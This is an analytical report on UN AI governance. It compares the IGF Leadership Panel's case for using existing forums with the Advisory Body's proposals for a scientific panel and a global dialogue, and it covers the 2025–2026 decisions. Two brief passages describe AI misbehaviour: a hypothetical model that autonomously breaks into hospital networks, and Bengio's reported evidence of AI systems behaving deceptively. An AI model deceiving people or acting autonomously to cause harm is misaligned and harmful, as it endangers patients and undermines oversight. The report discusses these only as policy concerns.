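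In October the Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board suggested changes to the review's draft outcome, which contained a UN research programme on AI and a fellowship for government officials. In its *Reflections on the WSIS+20 Zero Draft* (2025), the board asked that the research programme support the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, and that the fellowship help developing countries take part in that panel and in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It gave the IGF no part in either proposal. The board wanted to avoid duplication, the same concern that the Leadership Panel had raised against new mechanisms in 2024. Because the AI bodies now had approval, avoiding duplication meant connecting other UN work to them.

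### How the IGF's networks would contribute

The Leadership Panel's only recommendation specifically about AI in its 2025 report is to "leverage IGF networks for AI initiatives". The IGF Leadership Panel suggested three activities and a role for the NRIs, but no timetable or budget. Suppose that people in several countries were getting bad medical advice from chatbots in languages with little training data. The proposal could work like this:

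1. **Calls for papers.** The IGF would ask its networks for evidence. Doctors, researchers and patient groups could describe the errors they had seen.
2. **Regional consultations.** Participants from neighbouring countries would compare the evidence and work out which problems they shared.
3. **Input to global discussions.** The IGF would pass the findings to people working on AI governance internationally. The panel did not name a recipient or ask that anyone be obliged to reply.
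4. **National forums as hubs.** NRIs would supply local knowledge throughout. They would also bring people together at home to help their government prepare its own policy.

Under this recommendation, the IGF would provide input. It would not license models, write binding standards or settle disputes between governments, and the panel did not ask for it to be the only forum for AI governance. Other recommendations in the report also depend on cooperation with other bodies. The panel wanted the UN's digital office to take part in IGF sessions and suggested a liaison with the UN Group on the Information Society, through which IGF outcomes could reach UN agencies.

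### The case for an existing forum

The IGF already has people to consult. The panel counted more than 10,000 participants from 178 countries and 176 NRIs. A new body would need years to build a network like that, and governments would first have to agree on who could join.

Cost is an even stronger argument. The panel warned in its March 2025 *Outlook for IGF Future* that underrepresented regions cannot afford to take part in many similar UN initiatives. A small country might have two officials covering everything from broadband to AI. They can attend a national forum without a flight or a visa, and so can a local teacher or nurse. Gill added at the panel's public session in June 2025 that the UN's finances made it difficult to add forums and that existing ones could work better, alongside the new governance mechanisms then taking shape.

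An open forum can also take up a problem early. Bertrand de La Chapelle, who has taken part in the IGF since its beginning, told the same session that international organisations often lose four or five years before they address a new issue, because their governing bodies must reach consensus before adding it to the agenda. He called the IGF a "sandbox" for the UN, a place to experiment under looser rules. Maria Fernanda Garza compared the IGF to a canary in a coal mine. Their remarks are in the IGF transcript.

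Local forums may also raise issues that a global meeting would miss. A speaker from Ghana's IGF described a new forum there for children, whom few international AI meetings would hear from directly. Gill said that demand in Africa and elsewhere was shifting from basic connectivity to digital sovereignty, as countries wanted to create content, not just consume it. He warned of a coming AI divide.

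### Weaknesses the panel admits

The *Outlook* is unusually frank about the forum's problems. The IGF Leadership Panel listed these weaknesses and remedies:

| Weakness | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Unclear influence on global digital policy | Better communication, and follow-up to track what happens to IGF recommendations |
| Unequal representation, including of the Global South | More outreach, dedicated tracks for underrepresented voices and stronger NRIs |
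| No binding power, and little feedback on how the IGF uses people's input | Feedback loops and more transparent decision-making |
| Too much information and too little synthesis | Short summaries, infographics, thematic reports and AI tools to sort material |

The IGF's lack of binding power does the least damage to the panel's AI proposal, because the IGF can gather evidence without such power. The objection would be serious if the panel wanted the IGF to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. None of the remedies would give the IGF that power, and the panel did not ask for it.

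The IGF's unclear influence is a bigger problem. People who answer a call for papers need some reason to think that someone will read them. Ressa complained in June 2025 of "no action talk only", and the panel's remedy of tracking recommendations would at least show how often they lead to action. But the IGF can only track a response if the body receiving its input responds.

Uneven representation weakens the main argument for the networks. Lawyers and technology companies from a capital city can dominate a national forum just as they can a global one, and a call for papers favors people with time to write. The panel wants stronger NRIs but can't order them to become AI hubs because, as Cerf pointed out, they "blossomed on their own" and exist independently of the IGF.

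Lan Xue said IGF reports were often too long, technical and unstructured for decision-makers. He wanted policy briefs of five to eight pages that separate consensus from disagreement, timed to the calendars of bodies such as the General Assembly. Liaison officers would adapt the results for each body. This would suit AI policy, where a summary must arrive before a vote to be useful, but it would require paid staff.

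### The money

In February 2024 the panel said contributions to the IGF Trust Fund averaged $1.2 million a year, and it aimed to reach $5 million by early 2025. Of that, $3 million would cover the Secretariat's activities and the rest would be "forward funding". At the end of 2025 the panel reported "modest success". The fund had received about $500,000 in new private money that year. Added to the earlier average, that makes about $1.7 million, a little more than half of what the panel says the Secretariat needs each year.

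The panel's main remedy is to combine regular UN funding with larger contributions from industry and others. At a joint session in June 2025, the panel and the MAG also considered hiring a professional fundraiser and expected NRIs to find resources locally, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 MAG-Leadership Panel Joint Meeting* (2025).

Local budgets can be very small. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, told an IGF consultation in 2026 that its foundation had given more than $520,000 the previous year to the trust fund, 37 NRIs and 25 schools of internet governance. An equal split would give each roughly $8,000. That might pay for a one-day discussion of AI, but not a continuing programme of research and consultation.

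De La Chapelle compared the IGF to a wonderful car stuck at 40 kilometres an hour for lack of resources and focus. He also warned that bringing it further under normal UN processes would take away the freedom that makes it useful. The panel's request for regular UN funding therefore carries some risk, although a forum that depends on donors is less free than it may appear.

### What states decided in December 2025

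States granted the panel's main request on 17 December 2025, when they adopted the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the High-Level Meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) without a vote. The decision made the IGF permanent, as CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reported.

According to *WSIS+20 Outcomes*, a summary by the communication rights organisation WACC, states supported partnerships to build skills and wider access to AI resources. They also called for a survey of existing UN initiatives to find gaps in AI training and capacity. None of the AI provisions listed in the summary gives the IGF a task.

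Cassa and Esterhuysen pointed out in *Shaping the Future of the IGF* that making the IGF permanent does not settle how much it will matter. The Tunis mandate already allows the forum to identify emerging issues and bring them to the relevant bodies, so the panel's AI proposal needs no new authority. The forum would still need staff to run the consultations and an AI body willing to use the results.

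## The UN advisory body's case for new AI institutions, and what states built

In his video message to the Kyoto meeting in October 2023, António Guterres said he had set up the Leadership Panel to guide the IGF and help it find stable funding. In the next sentence, he announced that he was appointing a High-level Advisory Body on AI, which would make its first recommendations by the end of the year. According to the captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023* (2023), he also wanted to elevate the IGF's work and avoid duplication. He evidently expected the two bodies to complement each other, but within a year they were giving governments different advice.

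### The advisory body and its interim report

The Advisory Body had 39 members from 33 countries, whom Guterres chose from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They served for a year in a personal capacity. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a former Spanish digital minister, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, so Google employees helped lead both the Advisory Body and the IGF Leadership Panel.

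In the terms of reference, Guterres told the members to avoid duplicating existing forums and to use existing platforms. He also invited them to recommend the functions, form and timeline of a new international AI agency.

The interim report came out on 21 December 2023, two months after the body was formed. *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (Kaye 2024) gives its length as thirty pages. In the interim report, the members set out five principles, including that AI governance should rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. They also listed seven functions that international institutions might perform, ranked by how much authority each would need. Scanning for emerging risks and building scientific consensus would need the least, and enforcing compliance with agreed norms would need the most.

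The members then held 18 expert sessions with more than 500 participants and received over 250 written submissions. Some respondents wanted a new entity with "muscle and teeth". Others replied that states would first have to agree on treaty obligations for it to enforce.

### The gaps the body found

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, argued that existing arrangements for AI had gaps in representation, coordination and implementation.

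To assess representation, the UN advisory body checked which countries had joined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles, the G7's Hiroshima process and the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. Seven rich countries had joined all of them, and 118 countries had joined none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and none of the 29 in its Western group.

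The advisory body left the UN's own initiatives out of its count. All 118 countries could send people to the IGF to discuss AI, but that gave them no part in writing the G7's principles.

The coordination gap was partly inside the UN. The members found 29 documents on AI from UN and related organisations, none of them binding, and no overall strategy behind them. Each agency also works mainly with particular ministries. UNESCO, for example, deals with education and culture ministries and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) with telecoms ministries, so neither has a full view of the subject. Outside the UN, no global mechanism connected the organisations that write technical standards for AI.

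The advisory body found little follow-up on promises and no dedicated global fund for AI skills and equipment. None of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country.

### Seven recommendations

| Proposed institution | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Between 30 and 50 unpaid experts publish an annual report, quarterly digests and special reports on new risks |
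| Policy dialogue | Governments and others meet twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings, to compare policies and voluntarily share AI incidents |
| Standards exchange | Standards bodies, companies and civil society keep a register of definitions and standards and look for gaps |
| Capacity development network | UN-affiliated centres offer training, computing power and data to officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs |
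| Global fund | Public and private donors give money, computing time or data to countries that lack them |
| Data framework | A UN agency starts work on principles and model contracts for AI training data |
| AI office | A small team in the UN Secretariat supports the other six and advises the Secretary-General |

The body designed these as one system. The scientific panel would review research but not necessarily do its own, and its annual survey of risks would shape the agenda of the policy dialogue. The standards exchange would draw on the same experts. A single office would serve most of the system, which the members thought cheaper than having a different organisation support each part.

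The members estimated that the fund, the most expensive part of their proposal, would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated services. Even the lower figure is more than a hundred times the $3 million that the Leadership Panel thinks the IGF Secretariat needs.

### Why the body did not propose an agency

The members considered an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, but decided not to recommend one for the time being. They wrote that nobody had yet made the case for it, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. The members also wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

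The members discussed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model and found that it fits AI poorly. Nuclear weapons require specific materials, cost a lot to build and are hard to hide. AI has far more uses, companies hold much of the most advanced capability, and the members expected weaponised AI to be neither expensive nor hard to hide.

But they also warned that if governments wait for a threat to appear, the response may come too late. They listed possible triggers for creating an agency: the prospect of uncontrollable AI systems, systems that nobody can trace to a responsible person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". Until then, the scientific panel would watch for these developments.

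This compromise is reasonable only if someone acts when monitors report a danger, and the body left that decision to governments. Its own survey may have made the matter look less urgent. In May 2024, 78% of the 348 experts who responded were concerned or very concerned about damage to the integrity of information, Maria Ressa's main subject, but fewer than half said the same about AI systems taking unintended actions on their own.

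### What the report gives the IGF

The body mentioned the global IGF five times in the final report, and two of those mentions repeat others almost word for word. In its survey of existing initiatives, it named the forum as one of the "discussion arenas" where people have tried to bridge the divide between the public and private sectors. It also listed the annual IGF meeting, the ITU's AI for Good meeting and two other events that could host wider discussion of AI policy "in addition to the formal dialogue sessions". In a footnote on which parts of the UN could contribute to the dialogue, it listed the IGF for "multi-stakeholder engagement and dialogue".

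In the members' plan, the IGF is an optional venue outside the formal process. It has no assigned part in scientific assessment, standards or funding, and none of these passages refers to the Leadership Panel. The members wrote that the UN had no mandated, institutionalised dialogue on AI governance of the kind they wanted, but they didn't explain why governments could not assign that dialogue to the IGF.

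### The two bodies' overlap

Amandeep Singh Gill is the only member of the Leadership Panel on the Advisory Body's list, so he could carry arguments between the two. He was probably the Advisory Body's secretary, because its terms of reference provided for 38 members and a "member Secretary" and based the secretariat in his office.

The Advisory Body's list of its 2024 consultations includes the Russian IGF, one of the national forums, but no meeting with the Leadership Panel. The panel directed its objections to new mechanisms at the diplomats negotiating the Global Digital Compact, and it made most of them before the final report existed, so they are not a reply to the report's seven recommendations.

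### Where the two cases part

The Leadership Panel and the MAG treated digital cooperation as nearly the same as internet governance. The Advisory Body started instead from AI's inputs and effects, such as minerals, computing power, jobs and weapons, many of which have little to do with the internet.

Governments have no formal precedence at the IGF. The Advisory Body wanted them to lead the part of each dialogue session on national approaches, and wanted another part to draw on companies and civil society. Its members worried that the few companies that dominate AI could capture an open process. That is a fair concern, and the IGF's critics have raised it too. But in a government-led meeting, a minister may not want to hear from people who object to the state's use of facial recognition, and the IGF gives those people a better chance to speak.

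The Advisory Body has much the better argument on whether scientific assessment needs its own institution. Its members pointed out that AI research has moved into private companies, which know far more about their systems than governments do. They cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a precedent for settling what the evidence shows before governments negotiate. The IGF can collect evidence, but it has no comparable procedure for deciding which of two conflicting claims is right. Lan Xue's proposed policy briefs would help readers, but someone would still have to judge the science.

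**Do new bodies fill gaps or duplicate work?** The Leadership Panel's warning about parallel processes applies better to the policy dialogue than to the scientific panel. A dialogue in which governments, companies and campaigners compare AI policies resembles an IGF session. The Advisory Body tried to limit the burden by attaching the dialogue to existing UN meetings. This would spare a small delegation some travel but still give it another agenda to prepare for. The dialogue adds a reason for governments to attend and speak officially about AI.

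### An illustration: a dangerous capability

Suppose that in August 2026 a university team discovers that a widely used AI model can break into hospital networks without human help.

To use the IGF, the team would take the finding to a national forum or get a place in a session at the Nairobi meeting in December. A hospital's security staff and a health official could question the team and the model's developer there as equals. The organisers would write up the main points, and the IGF Secretariat might include one in its Messages. Under the Leadership Panel's 2025 proposal, national forums could also collect reports from local hospitals for an international AI body. But nobody at the IGF would have the job of repeating the team's tests or ruling on them, so the published record might include both the warning and the developer's denial.

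If the Scientific Panel works as the Advisory Body intended, it could first publish a special report, comparing the team's tests with other research and explaining what remains uncertain. Its co-chairs could brief the General Assembly. Governments could then compare their responses at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and, if they chose to, disclose similar attacks. The Dialogue's next session is in May 2027, nine months after the discovery.

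The IGF would therefore hear about the problem sooner and from more of the people affected, while the Scientific Panel would give governments a better reason to believe the problem is real. Neither route would let the UN make the developer hand over the model or stop selling it, so a national regulator or court would have to do that.

### What states agreed

Heads of state adopted the Compact by consensus on 22 September 2024, according to a timeline from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. In the Compact's section on AI, they committed to creating an independent scientific panel and starting a global dialogue open to governments and other stakeholders. They also asked Guterres to develop voluntary ways of financing AI skills and resources in developing countries.

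The seven recommendations gave states "inspiration" for the Compact, according to the OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The final report appeared in the same month as the Compact, so the interim report and the members' briefings to governments probably influenced the text more.

In August 2025 the General Assembly created both bodies in resolution 79/325. Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, later told delegates that the Scientific Panel would update them up to twice a year, according to a United Nations transcript. The Advisory Body had proposed holding the Dialogue twice a year, but states made it annual.

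### Ressa and the Scientific Panel

Ressa and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chair the 40-member Scientific Panel. Guterres introduced them as co-chairs on 1 July 2026 (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). The member list in the panel's Preliminary Report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) matches these details.

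The IGF's membership list still showed Ressa as vice-chair of the Leadership Panel that month. Speaking for that panel in April 2024, she had recommended using existing bodies and adapting them as needed, but she was now helping to lead a new one, the Scientific Panel. Her recommendation and her new role are compatible, because the IGF never had a body of experts to assess the science. She also serves on the Scientific Panel in a personal capacity, so her appointment doesn't show that the Leadership Panel has endorsed it.

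The experts released their Preliminary Report on the day of the press conference. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), a notice from Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics. The experts also concluded that AI's benefits are more likely to reach places that already have strong institutions, skills and infrastructure. Other communities may come to depend on systems designed elsewhere for different needs, as CADE reported.

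Bengio went further in a UN News interview published in allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* (2026). He cited growing evidence that AI systems behave deceptively and said scientists could not guarantee that more capable ones would not cause catastrophic harm, even without a malicious user. This concern is close to the Advisory Body's first trigger for considering an agency, the prospect of uncontrollable AI.

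In the same interview, Ressa repeated her argument about lies on social media. She said no country could deal with AI alone and that the UN was the body that could do it, then asked, "will its Member States move?" The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the panel's mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". Ressa's question is in tension with that mandate. A co-chair can explain the evidence without difficulty, but governments that dislike the panel's findings may treat her calls for action as a reason to doubt them.

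### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired it. López presented it as a chance for an inclusive discussion that went beyond governments. Tammsaar said that the United States and China were home to nearly all the developers of the most advanced AI, and that developing countries feared falling too far behind to catch up.

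Legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns assessed the meeting in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). They valued it as a place to compare countries' approaches to regulation and, where appropriate, make them work together, but found little common ground in the participants' written statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom.

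The scholars concluded that a human rights approach divides governments. Their evidence is suggestive, but leaving human rights out of a statement is weaker evidence of disagreement than objecting to them. Japan's statement also left them out, even though Japan led the G7's work on trustworthy AI.

The scholars found even less on security. Governments often called for some coordination but said very little about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace. The most promising subject was access to the technology and the ability to govern it, on which the scholars thought the UN could secure commitments. A focus on these would suit the countries Tammsaar described and bring the Dialogue closer to the Leadership Panel's usual subjects, connectivity and skills.

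López called the Dialogue the UN's first platform for discussing AI governance, and the scholars called it the first universal forum of its kind with a General Assembly mandate. Both descriptions are fair for a meeting devoted to AI, but governments, companies and campaigners had discussed AI governance almost three years earlier at the IGF in Kyoto, a UN meeting open to every country.
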